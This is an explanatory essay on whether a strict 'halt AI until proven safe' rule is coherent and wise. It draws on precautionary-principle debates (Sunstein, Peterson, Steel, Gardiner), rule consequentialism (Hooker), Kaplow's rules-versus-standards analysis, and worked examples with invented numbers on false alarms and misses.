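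Governments, however, have not always followed even the weak version. During the outbreak of BSE ("mad cow disease") in British cattle, officials mistook "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm", according to research that the OECD cites. Steel also finds a real constraint in the Rio wording, which he reads as a "meta-principle", a rule about which decision rules to use. It excludes any rule that uncertainty can paralyse. A cost-benefit analysis that needs numerical probabilities would be excluded when nobody can supply them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

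### Sunstein's objection: halting is risky too

The other half of the dilemma concerns strong versions. Sunstein's argument runs as follows:

1. A strong precautionary principle requires officials to restrict any step that carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive.
2. Imposing a restriction is itself a step.
3. Restrictions nearly always carry possible risks to health, safety or the environment.
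4. The principle therefore forbids the restriction that it has just required. Since it also forbids leaving the activity alone, it forbids every option.

The claim that restrictions carry risks is the one that needs evidence. Sunstein points out that slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have helped them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Restrictions also cost money, which can harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy.

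Sunstein uses the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, a limit of 50 parts per billion might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Some economists estimate that regulation leads to one extra death for every $7 million it costs, through its effect on incomes. Others estimate $15 million or $50 million. At $7 million per death, the stricter limit might cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, but his argument doesn't require him to, because a strong precautionary principle applies even to speculative risks.

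He thinks people overlook the contradiction because they consider only some of the risks. After sniper attacks around Washington in 2002, residents took many precautions, some of which, such as driving more, probably put them in more danger.

One reply is that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most formulations refer to severe harm, and the two sets of risks are often very unequal. This reply defends moderate versions well, but it does not help the strict halting rule, which applies however severe the possible harm.

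Whether the strict halting rule contradicts itself depends on its scope. Nobody can prove that halting AI work is safe. As Stewart (2024) observes in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction, or it might delay large improvements in the lives of millions. If the rule covers everything people do, including what governments do, it forbids the halt it requires. If it covers only the work of AI developers, it doesn't contradict itself and always requires them to stop.

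The narrower scope then needs a justification. Sandin has suggested that a precaution is always against a particular danger people have in mind. On this view, prescribing antibiotics to surgical patients would be a precaution against infection, and bacterial resistance would not count. Steel objects that this is no reason to ignore a plausible and serious harm from the precaution itself.

Others appeal to the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. A company that trains a dangerous model would cause harm, while a company that stops would only fail to provide benefits. But Steel notes that regulating is also an action, so a government whose regulation injures people has caused harm too. A defender of the halt could answer that withholding a possible new medicine is different from poisoning somebody. That may be right, but it only justifies giving the harms of halting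 less weight, not leaving them out.

### Peterson's proof

Sunstein's argument relies on facts about what restrictions do. In a 2006 article, *The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to do without them. He considered people who choose between options, know the possible outcomes and can rank many of them by likelihood, but have no numerical probabilities. He called an outcome "fatal" if it was bad enough for precaution to apply. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, lists the four conditions that Peterson's more general theorem shows to be incompatible:

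- **Precaution.** Prefer the option that is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
- **Trade-offs.** If an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better ordinary outcome, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
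- **Ordering.** Preferences cover every pair of options and are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Peterson thought the last three were reasonable and concluded that the precautionary principle cannot be a rule for choosing actions. He still allowed it a role in guiding beliefs.

A later theorem, in Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), makes the source of the conflict easier to see. It drops one of Peterson's conditions and weakens the one about trade-offs. Suppose officials ignore differences of less than one percentage point in the risk of disaster and otherwise choose the safer plan. Plans A, B, C and D carry risks of 2.0%, 2.4%, 2.8% and 3.2%, and each brings much larger ordinary benefits than the one before. The officials may prefer B to A, C to B and D to C, because each increase in risk is too small to count. But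 D is 1.2 points riskier than A, so precaution requires them to prefer A to D, which makes their preferences circular.

They could instead ignore any risk below a fixed level. Stefánsson shows that this avoids the circle but makes it impossible to judge policies separately. Suppose the level is 1% and a regulator considers twenty AI models, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. Each model passes on its own. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is

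1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

so the same test rejects the twenty together. To be consistent, the regulator would have to evaluate at once everything it will ever consider, which Stefánsson says is not feasible. The same problem affects the softened halting rule that asks developers for good evidence that the chance of disaster is below 1%.

The strict halting rule has no such allowance for small risks, and it violates the condition about trade-offs because no benefit can make up for missing proof. Peterson's theorem therefore does not show that the rule is inconsistent. Boyer-Kassem similarly argues, about precaution in general, that anyone who thinks ordinary benefits cannot compensate for fatal outcomes has already rejected Peterson's condition about trade-offs. But Stefánsson notes that a principle that allows no trade-offs lets any increase in catastrophic risk, however tiny, outweigh any benefit.

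Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson misstated precaution, because under Peterson's condition only the likeliest fatal outcome of each option counts. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a team must repair a leaking nuclear plant by one of two methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that method Y kills the team in one scenario with a 10% chance, while method X kills them in six scenarios with a 5% chance each. Under Peterson's condition, the team would compare 10% with 5% and choose X, although X is three times as likely to kill them.

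His remaining objection is that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, but some of the most important cases for precaution have involved harms that nobody had thought of, such as chlorofluorocarbon damage to the ozone layer. This matters for advanced AI because we have no such list for it. Stewart replies that a list can be vague and provisional, and doubts that the principle has any interesting use without one.

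Stewart also proves a simpler conflict that does not require a complete ranking of options. Suppose two reactor designs are equally likely to melt down, but one is more likely to produce cheap power. The common-sense choice is that one, but one of Peterson's formulations of precaution treats equal chances of a fatal outcome as a tie, so it rules out neither design. Defenders of precaution can avoid this conflict by using the other benefits to break ties, and Stewart accepts that some would.

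These proofs show that defenders of the precautionary principle must give something up, usually some of their willingness to accept a small risk of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary benefits, but not that the principle contradicts itself. Steel reads Stefánsson's results the same way.

### Gardiner's restriction to the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin is absurdly cautious. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, it recommends the first, even if the outcome of 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner borrows conditions from Rawls to limit when people should use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as follows:

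- People cannot know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or know them only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, meaning that the threats are credible.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He also thinks his principle fits climate change, and that the disagreement there is about whether its conditions are met.

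The strict halting rule fails as a general rule because it applies without checking whether the conditions for using maximin hold. Drug regulators can estimate likelihoods from trials, and patients care a lot about a new drug's possible benefits. A small weather-forecasting model has no unacceptable outcome. Maximin does not support a halt in these cases.

A halt limited to superintelligence has a better chance of meeting the conditions for maximin. Estimates of the likelihoods are very unreliable, extinction is unacceptable, and many experts find the threat credible. The condition about gains is harder to satisfy, because somebody with an incurable disease may care enormously about what advanced AI could discover. Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh, and people who think this about extinction could accept the condition.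 Using maximin also requires that the halt guarantee an acceptable minimum. If one country stops and others continue, the worst outcome may be the same as if it had not stopped, in which case maximin gives it no reason to stop.

Steel doubts that Gardiner's principle is much help in hard cases. As Steel reads it, the principle recommends a precaution only if it is certain to avoid catastrophe and sacrifices very little, and almost any sensible decision rule would do the same. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that the diverse precautions sailors and other navigators take match them better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) proposes justifying attention to the worst case by people's aversion to risk instead of their dislike of unknown odds. On that view,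 a reliable estimate of the chance of an AI disaster would not remove the reason for caution.

Other writers think precaution means minimising regret, the shortfall from the best result that was possible. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would certainly harm animals that drink the water.

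| | Only iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst result is then −12, compared with −17 if the iron is added. Minimising regret recommends adding the iron, because the largest regret from adding it is 5, compared with 7 from doing nothing and failing to save the lake. Both rules have defenders as interpretations of precaution, so "take the precautionary choice" does not settle whether to add the iron. The strict halting rule would forbid it, because nobody can prove it safe.

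### Steel's tests of consistency and proportionality

A common reply to Sunstein is to require a minimum amount of evidence for a threat before precaution applies. Steel thinks the problem then recurs, because the harms of a precaution may also meet that minimum. Officials who cite a scientifically plausible danger from AI would also have to consider any scientifically plausible danger from halting it.

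His own account lets the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy vary, and each combination is one "version" of the principle. One version is "If it is possible that an activity might lead to irreversible harm, ban it." Another would replace the activity with an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will cause irreversible harm.

Steel then requires the precaution to pass two tests of proportionality. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. In practice, officials would choose a safety target, treat any failure to meet it as the harm, and adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent results.

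The strict halting rule fails the consistency test if it covers all activities, because halting is itself an activity that nobody has proven safe. It fails the efficiency test even if it covers only AI developers, because it requires a halt when a less burdensome precaution would be enough. For example, a medical chatbot that sometimes gives wrong doses might need only a pharmacist to check its answers.

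A narrower version of the principle can be consistent, such as "if there is credible scientific evidence that training a system could lead to human extinction, halt the training". An opponent could show that this rule is inconsistent only with equally credible evidence that the halt could lead to extinction. Someone might argue that humanity will need advanced AI to survive a pandemic, but that claim would need equally strong support. Lost income or delayed medicines would not make the rule inconsistent, since it concerns only extinction.

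Steel's method therefore answers Sunstein by requiring the same standard on both sides. Officials would still have to show that neither monitoring nor limits on what the system could do would be an adequate and less costly alternative.

Sandin offers another interpretation, which treats caution as a virtue like courage or honesty. People should do what a cautious agent would do in the circumstances. A cautious agent would hardly adopt a policy that defeats itself, so this version of the principle avoids paralysis. It is also unlikely to support the strict halting rule for every technology. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the proposal incomplete because Sandin does not specify the circumstances. Two cautious regulators could look at the same AI model and disagree about whether to stop it.

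### How officials have used it

The OECD finds that officials apply the principle with wide discretion, often in heavily politicised decisions. Governments have no consistent national style of precaution. Comparative studies have not supported the common belief that Europe is generally more cautious than the United States. In one of them, the political scientist David Vogel found that American health, safety and environmental rules were stricter from 1960 to 1990, after which European governments became more willing to regulate. Researchers struggle to find a regular pattern even within Britain or the United States. How cautious a government is depends more on the particular risk, public concern and political pressure than on the country.

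The precautionary principle can support opposite decisions depending on which danger officials start from, as with nuclear power. Opponents have long invoked precaution against reactors because of accidents and long-lived waste. The OECD asks whether, given the danger from climate change, the precautionary choice might now be to keep them.

The OECD also cites a study of 88 alleged false alarms, which found that only four had led to unnecessary measures. This is evidence against the claim that precaution is usually a response to dangers that aren't real. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate for precautionary rules, because the study examined only alleged false alarms, and people seldom make that allegation about products that were wrongly blocked.

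Most versions of the precautionary principle are not rules in the narrower sense, which excludes broad principles. Stirling accepts this and sees no defect in it. He compares precaution with legal principles such as proportionality, which also need detailed procedures before anyone can apply them. In his view, precaution means gathering more information, considering more alternatives and examining the case for doing nothing as closely as the case for acting. Peterson, by contrast, thinks a principle without precise instructions gives no guidance on what to do.

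The wording of a precautionary rule matters less for evaluating it as a general policy than how much discretion it leaves officials. Predicting the results of the Rio wording requires predicting how particular officials will interpret it, since the text is compatible with either banning or approving a crop. The strict halting rule would leave officials far less choice, mainly over what counts as proof and which activities the rule covers. The precautionary principle's mixed record is therefore weak evidence about how the strict halting rule would work, whether supporters or opponents cite it.

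## Why judge rules instead of single decisions?

A precautionary rule can be consistent and still be bad. A law banning AI training on Tuesdays, for example, would not contradict itself, but it would help nobody. The obvious way to choose between consistent rules is to ask which would leave people better off. Consequentialism is a family of moral theories that judge things by how good their results are. Its two main branches apply that test to different things.

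Under act consequentialism, an act is wrong if the person could have done something else with better results. Rule consequentialists instead judge an act by the best set of general rules, so breaking one of those rules can be wrong even when it would do more good in that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes George Berkeley as arguably the first rule consequentialist. He wrote in 1712 that people should frame rules with the good of mankind in mind, but let the rules themselves guide their actions.

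### A test of rightness and a way of deciding

A moral theory can offer a test of whether an act was right, a procedure for deciding what to do, or both. Most act consequentialists judge each act by its expected results but don't advise people to make every decision by estimating those results. The philosopher Brad Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of a boss who asks an employee whether he left work early yesterday. He did, nobody saw him, and he is nearly certain that the truth will only cause friction. He follows a rule against lying, as act consequentialists generally advise, and tells the truth. By their test he did wrong, because a lie would have had better expected results. Rule consequentialists use the rule both to decide what to do and to judge the act, so they conclude that he did right.

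An official who enforces an AI law can end up in the employee's position. Suppose the law forbids training runs above a certain size, and the official is confident that one model above the limit would do more good than harm. An act consequentialist might advise the official to make a habit of enforcing the limit, yet still judge that blocking this model was wrong. A rule consequentialist would ask only whether the limit belongs to the best set of rules.

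Passing a law is itself an act, so an act consequentialist in a legislature has to add up the law's effects on every case it covers, just as a rule consequentialist would. The two theories therefore differ mainly about what officials should do when a good rule gives a bad answer.

### Four reasons to decide by rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four reasons why consequentialists advise against calculating the results of each act from scratch. These reasons fit private individuals, who often have to decide in seconds. Some may not apply to a regulator, which may have hundreds of staff and months to decide.

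One reason is that people may not know their options, the possible results of each, how good or bad those results would be, or how likely they are. A regulator's staff can list the options for an AI model and describe many of the possible results, but more time will not give them a reliable probability for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The legislators who write a rule lack that probability too, and they know even less about models that nobody has designed yet. Missing information is a reason to prefer a rule only if the rule depends on something officials can observe, such as the amount of computation in a training run. The strict halting rule meets this condition, since officials can easily see that a developer has no proof of safety. But the same is true of almost every model, so this does not help officials tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

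Gathering information also takes time and effort. Hooker imagines a commuter choosing between two cheap bicycles. If the commuter spends months on research and loses 45 minutes a day by walking in the meantime, the lost time outweighs anything gained by choosing the better bicycle.

For a large AI model, research is more likely to pay. Take the invented regulator who weighs 100 units of benefit against a possible harm of 10,000, and suppose the chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. The average is 1.25%, so the expected harm is 125 and the regulator refuses, which gains nothing. An investigation that settled the figure would lead to approval half the time, with a net gain of 50. On average it is worth

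½ × 50 + ½ × 0 = 25 units

and the regulator should pay for it if it costs less than that. If the application is for a small weather-forecasting model that could do little harm and brings a benefit of 2 units, an investigation costing 5 is a waste. The regulator would do better to approve such models as a class. The cost of information is thus a good reason for having rules about small, common systems, but the rules it supports are permissive ones.

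People also miscalculate, especially when they are in a hurry or have something to gain. Trained staff with months to work should avoid most rushed mistakes, but they may still be biased. Officials have a reason to refuse too often, because harmful approvals are easier to detect than mistaken refusals, though those who hope to work for a developer later also have a reason to approve too often. A rule written in advance protects against favouritism if the people writing it do not know whom it will help. When only a handful of companies build the largest models, the rule's writers may know this, and then their bias affects every case.

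The remaining reason is that rules affect what other people expect. If people broke promises whenever they calculated that it was for the best, others would stop relying on promises. Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites three people who argued that trust would break down, including the economist John Harsanyi, and two who argued that it would not, Peter Singer and David Lewis.

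For a regulator this is probably the most important of the four, because it still applies when the regulator has more staff and more time. Companies plan years ahead and respond to what they expect officials to do. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow notes in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) that when governments regularly help the victims of natural disasters, they encourage people to build on flood plains. Each payment may look right on its own, since the flood has already happened, but the expectation of payment leads people to build more houses where the next flood could hit.

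Suppose an AI model would bring 100 units of benefit and 50 of expected harm, and training it requires computers that cost 80 and have no other use. Before the company buys the computers, the project is worth −30 and the regulator should stop it. After the company has bought them, allowing the training is worth 50, so a regulator who considers only the present decision will approve it. A company that foresees this will buy the computers before applying for approval. A firm, public rule can remove that incentive.

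### Hooker's version of the theory

Hooker's theory is the best-known modern form of rule consequentialism. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if about 90% of people in each new generation internalised it. To internalise a code is to become disposed to follow it, to feel guilty about breaking it, and to believe these attitudes are justified.

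Expected value here depends on probabilities that the available evidence supports, so a guess by a frightened official or a hopeful company does not count just because they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that these calculations will often be impressionistic, but that legislators often say they are guided by such judgements.

Hooker chose the figure of 90% because rules have to work even when some people ignore them. If everybody accepted a code perfectly, teaching rules about punishment would have no benefit, and the best code would leave them out. The figure is close enough to 100% to keep the idea that moral rules are for everyone, but low enough that the code must still deal with lawbreakers.

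Teaching a code also has costs, because people need time and effort to learn rules and they resist demanding ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Code A is simple and undemanding and would have a value of n once people had accepted it. Code B is more complicated and more demanding and would have a value of n + 5. Teaching Code A costs 1, and teaching Code B costs 7. The totals are:

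Code A: n − 1

Code B: n + 5 − 7 = n − 2

Code A wins, although Code B would be better if people could learn it for nothing.

The equivalent costs of an AI law are drafting it, training inspectors, and working out what it requires of each company. They seem to favour the strict halting rule, which is about as simple as a rule can be. But Hooker's theory concerns rules that every child has to learn, whereas only the people who build and inspect AI systems need to understand a rule about training them. Kaplow describes complicated regulations about which roads drivers may use to carry hazardous substances. Most drivers ignore them without harming anybody, while those who regularly carry such loads learn them. If teaching Code B subtracted only 2 from its value, it would be worth n + 3 and would be better than Code A. Simplicity is therefore a smaller advantage in AI regulation than in everyday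 morality.

If two codes have equal expected value, Hooker would choose the one closer to conventional morality. Hooker reasons that social changes regularly have unexpected consequences, most of them apparently bad, and that larger changes leave more room for them. Both sides of the AI dispute could use this argument. Opponents of a halt can point out that it would be a large change in the law. Supporters can answer that advanced AI would change society far more than a halt would, so the same worry favours stopping. As Hooker states it, the tie-breaker compares codes rather than technologies, which helps the opponents, but it applies only when the codes have equal expected value.

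### The disaster clause

The strict halting rule would probably not belong to the best code. It is easy to learn, and it would reassure people who fear AI, but the loss of every harmless activity it stops counts against its expected value. A rule limited to systems that could plausibly cause a catastrophe would keep most of the protection while stopping far fewer harmless activities. The strict rule could be better only if most of the things nobody can prove safe were very dangerous, or if officials were very bad at telling which systems belonged in the narrower group.

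A halting rule inside the code would also have an exception, because Hooker includes an overriding rule that people should prevent disaster even if they have to break other rules to do it. This overriding rule does not require people to make more than a significant sacrifice over their lives.

People could invoke the clause for a halt. Suppose the law allows training below a certain size, and officials learn that a small model is about to give a terrorist group what it needs to make a deadly virus. They should stop the model even though the law permits it. People could also invoke the clause against a halt, for example if the law forbids all large training runs, a pandemic begins, and the best hope of a treatment is a model above the limit.

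Defenders of the halt cannot avoid this problem by distinguishing between causing harm and withholding a benefit. Hooker counts the starvation of strangers as a disaster, and holds that people who could relieve it must help, up to a limit on how much they must sacrifice. Patients who die for lack of a treatment are in a similar position.

Hooker and Fletcher (2008) say in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that if both sides can point to a disaster, officials should prevent the bigger one. That is sensible, but it requires officials to make the estimates they hoped to avoid by having a rule. Probability is a further difficulty, because Hooker's examples involve disasters that will happen unless somebody breaks a promise or tells a lie, whereas people on both sides of the AI debate argue about disasters that might happen. A disaster clause that covers only near-certain disasters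 would seldom justify halting a model in advance, while one that also covers unlikely disasters would apply to so many decisions that the rule it is supposed to override would have little effect.

It is also unclear how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster. The philosopher Leonard Kahn imagined a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. Kahn then reduced the number of victims one at a time and suggested that at some point the outcome must stop being a disaster. Another philosopher, Richard Arneson, had asked why breaking a rule should be right to avoid a disaster but wrong to avoid a near disaster. Kahn answered that there is an exact line, and that an outcome is a disaster if letting everyone break the rule to prevent it would have better results than not letting them.

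Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, disagrees, arguing that what counts as a disaster depends on the rule. One tortured Londoner is enough to justify a lie, so the puzzle arises only if John has to do something worse than lie, such as cut off Harriet's finger. Even then, people would find it very hard to internalise a rule under which one victim more or less made a great moral difference. The best code would therefore leave the boundary vague, which Woollard considers a point in the theory's favour because some cases really are hard.

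Hooker thinks the harm needed to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule: a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but only a much larger one can justify seriously injuring innocent people. This is awkward for the strict halting rule, which covers systems with very different stakes. It would take an enormous disaster to justify breaking a halt on a system that might kill everyone, while a halt on an unproven weather model is trivial. Nobody can therefore say in general how much harm would justify an exception to the strict halting rule.

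An exact limit is sometimes useful even when the danger does not rise sharply there. Woollard's example is the 70 mph limit on British motorways, which helps drivers avoid dangerous speeds and makes penalties fairer. A limit on the size of training runs has similar advantages, because the same few companies meet it repeatedly and each is tempted to think its own case is different. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is defensible on these grounds, although a run just above it is hardly more dangerous than one just below. Emergencies are too rare and too varied for an exact limit, so somebody has to decide whether the disaster clause applies. If developers can decide, the halt will not restrain anyone who is confident enough that it does. A court or legislature would be harder to persuade, but it might act too slowly in a pandemic.

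Losses that fall short of a disaster matter too. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, argues that people always have a reason to prevent harm, and that the disaster-prevention clause identifies the cases in which that reason outweighs others rather than creating a special reason to prevent disasters. On this view, delays to medicines count against a halt even if they do not justify breaking it, and legislators choosing between two halting rules should give those delays weight.

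### Rule-worship and collapse

In a 1956 paper, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would clearly be better. He argued that people who value a rule for its results have no reason to keep it when they know that breaking it would have better results.

The disaster clause covers the worst of these cases. In the others, a rule consequentialist accepts a somewhat worse result, and Hooker explains why this can be sensible by comparing two ways of making decisions. One leads to 990 acts with the best possible results and 10 disasters, and the other leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than the best. With invented values of 10 units for each of the best acts, 9 for each slightly worse one and −1,000 for each disaster, the first way totals −100 and the second 9,000. Somebody who cannot tell in advance which 10 acts will be disastrous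 should decide in the second way, even though none of the resulting acts is the best available.

This argument supports a rule that is slightly worse in most cases. It supports the strict halting rule less, because that rule loses the whole benefit of every harmless activity it stops. The disasters it prevents must be very large or fairly common to make up for that loss.

Some critics add that the theory is incoherent, because it tells people to choose rules for their results and then to forgo better results by following them. Hooker replies that he defends rule consequentialism because he thinks it gives a better impartial justification for people's considered moral beliefs than any rival theory, not because he starts from the aim of getting the best results. That reply is not much use in AI policy, where people usually defend a restriction by its results. A more practical answer is that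 officials who depart from a rule whenever it seems better will sometimes be wrong, and that companies will learn which arguments persuade them.

In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), the philosopher David Lyons made the best-known case for a different objection, that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. Whenever stealing would do more good than not stealing, a rule against stealing would have better results with an exception for that case. With all such exceptions added, the rule requires exactly what act consequentialism requires. The strict halting rule could collapse in the same way. Legislators might exempt weather models, then medical chatbots whose answers a pharmacist checks, and eventually any training that would do more good than harm, which would return officials to judging case by case.

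Rule consequentialists reply that the best code is the one that would do the most good once people have learned it, counting the burden of learning it, and not if everybody followed it perfectly. A rule with endless exceptions is hard to learn, tempts people to decide that an exception covers whatever they want to do, and leaves others unsure what to expect.

The difficulty of learning complex rules is a fairly weak reason to keep AI rules simple, since the people who must learn them are specialists. A much stronger reason is the temptation to exploit exceptions. A company with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake could argue that almost any model fell within an exception for beneficial training. But simple rules can also be easy to evade. Kaplow notes that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax laws, and that a more complex law can cost less overall if it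 discourages them. A bare limit on the size of a training run, for example, might lead a developer to divide one run into two. The best rule for AI would probably have a few exceptions that an outsider can check and some provisions against evasion, but no exception for whatever seems beneficial.

### How many people will follow the rule?

Hooker and Fletcher report that Michael Ridge, a philosopher who also favours judging rules by their results, objected to Hooker's 90% acceptance figure. Ridge argued that the figure is arbitrary, since 75% or 99% would serve as well, and that the best rules for a society where 90% of people accept them may be bad where only 60% do. His example was moral preaching, which seems arrogant if nearly everyone already accepts good rules but may be a duty if many people do not. He proposed a variable-rate version of the theory, which would choose the rules with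 the highest average expected value across every level of acceptance.

Hooker and Fletcher answer that Hooker's code can already recommend preaching where it would work, because the code includes rules about doing good and preventing disaster. They also object to the use of averages, with this example:

| Share of people who accept the code | Value of Code A | Value of Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 323 |
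| 50% | 100 | −10 |
| 1% | 100 | −10 |
| Average | 100 | 101 |

Ridge's method selects Code B, which is worse than Code A unless everybody accepts it. A worldwide halt on AI training might resemble Code B if it were extremely valuable when every developer stopped but harmful when only the careful ones did. Hooker and Fletcher acknowledge that Ridge could leave out unattainable levels of acceptance, but one unusually good result at an attainable level could still distort the average.

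In *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, Smith suggests judging each code at the level of acceptance where its benefits, minus the costs of reaching that level, would be greatest. Of the three methods, this is closest to what a legislature does, because a legislature can raise compliance by paying for more inspectors and has to decide whether the increase is worth the money.

Low compliance can also make a rule unfair to those who keep it. Hooker credits Lyons with the objection that rule consequentialism may require people to make sacrifices for the environment even when others ignore the rule and the sacrifices do no good. Derek Parfit, who came to defend a form of rule consequentialism, replied that one of the best rules would be not to make sacrifices that do no good at all. The natural way to include this in a code is to make some duties depend on what others do.

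Smith shows that such conditional rules have their own problem, which is that we can't say how good they are even if everyone obeys them. Suppose three factories stand on a river that stays healthy if at most one of them discharges its waste but becomes badly polluted if two or three do. Burning the waste does no environmental damage but costs more. Under Smith's rules, a factory should burn its waste if exactly one of the others is discharging, because that saves the river, and should otherwise discharge. If all three discharge, each is obeying the rules, since burning its own waste would not save the river. If one discharges and two burn, each is also obeying the rules. The river can therefore end up polluted or healthy when every factory obeys. Two countries that each promised to halt AI training if the other did would have the same problem, because they could keep their promises by both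 halting or by both carrying on.

Smith also points out that a rule's value depends on what people do when they reject it. If nine out of ten developers comply with a halt, the result may be almost as good as a complete halt or hardly better than none, depending on how careful the tenth is.

### Exact rules and open standards

Lawyers face a similar choice when they decide how much of a law's content to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule more narrowly than rule consequentialists do. A rule in this sense has its content before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or official decides a case. For example, a rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a judge to decide which ones qualify.

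A rule generally costs more to write, because somebody has to study the substances first. A standard costs more to use, because every company has to guess what a judge will decide and every judge has to investigate. If writing the rule costs F more than writing the standard, and each use of the rule saves s, then the rule is cheaper after n uses if

n × s > F

If a rule costs 500 more to write than a standard but saves 10 each time it is used, it recovers the extra cost after 50 uses. Kaplow therefore favours rules for things that happen often, such as many small firms disposing of dry-cleaning fluid, and standards for unusual cases that may never arise.

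For AI, this suggests exact rules for the many similar small systems and a standard for the few very large training runs, which differ from one another. A safety case fits a standard well, because the developer can address its own model's dangers and the regulator can judge the result. The treaty's limit on computation is a rule in Kaplow's sense. The strict halting rule is harder to classify. If "proven" means certain, the rule's content is already fixed and almost nothing passes. If it means "proven to the regulator's satisfaction", the halting rule is a standard, and companies will learn what it requires only when officials start deciding applications.

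Kaplow notes that the difference matters less for licences than for lawsuits, because an official who grants or refuses a licence settles the question before the activity begins. A company that applies for permission to train a model doesn't need to predict the decision to avoid breaking the law. But it may still need to predict the decision before spending money on computers, so clear rules have some value even under a licensing system.

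Kaplow's argument suggests that rules can still be useful in a field that changes as quickly as AI, even though officials can adapt standards without new legislation. Legislatures and agencies often revise detailed rules, such as tax codes, and he argues that the prospect of revision makes a rule less valuable but not useless. Officials also turn standards into rules over time, since their early decisions become precedents for later ones. They could learn from each application as it arrives, but Kaplow thinks that commissioning a study at the start is usually a more efficient way to collect the same information.

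## How do mistakes add up when one rule covers many cases?

Legislators can compare a strict rule with a lenient one even though they can't know which of the technologies covered will turn out to be harmful. It is enough to estimate how many will, how often officials will misjudge a technology, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### A thousand technologies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule will cover 1,000 new technologies and that 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. Each false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, the benefit people lose when officials halt a safe technology. Each miss, when officials permit a harmful one, causes a loss of L units. Halting a harmful technology or permitting a safe one causes no loss.

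Officials could halt everything, permit everything, or halt only what fails a test. The test catches 8 of the 10 harmful technologies and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 safe ones.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost | L = 5 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 0 | 10 | 10L | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Use the test | 99 | 2 | 2L + 99 | 109 | 299 | 2,099 |
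| Halt everything | 990 | 0 | 990 | 990 | 990 | 990 |

Compared with permitting everything, the test prevents 8 misses but adds 99 false alarms, or about 12 per miss prevented. Halting everything prevents the other 2 misses but adds 891 more false alarms, or about 446 per miss prevented. If a miss is L times as bad as a false alarm, permitting everything does the least harm when L is below about 12, the test when L is between about 12 and 446, and halting everything when L is above that.

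If nobody can prove any of the technologies safe, the strict halting rule has the same effect as the bottom row. Its supporters have to believe either that an average miss does more than 446 times as much damage as the loss of a safe technology, or that no test as good as this one exists. They can still think that most technologies are safe.

When L is 100, the test flags 107 technologies, of which only 8 are harmful. Judged one at a time, more than nine in ten of the halts are mistakes, but the policy's total loss is still less than a third of the loss under either alternative.

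A test is worth using only if it carries some information. If officials tossed a coin for each technology, they would expect 5 misses and 495 false alarms, for a total loss of 5L + 495. That is halfway between the losses from halting everything and permitting everything, so one of those two policies is always at least as good. Without a better test than a coin, officials should permit everything if L is below 99 and halt everything if it is above.

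Adding up losses this way assumes that people can absorb each one and go on to the next case, which is false when a loss prevents any further cases.

### Where to set the cutoff

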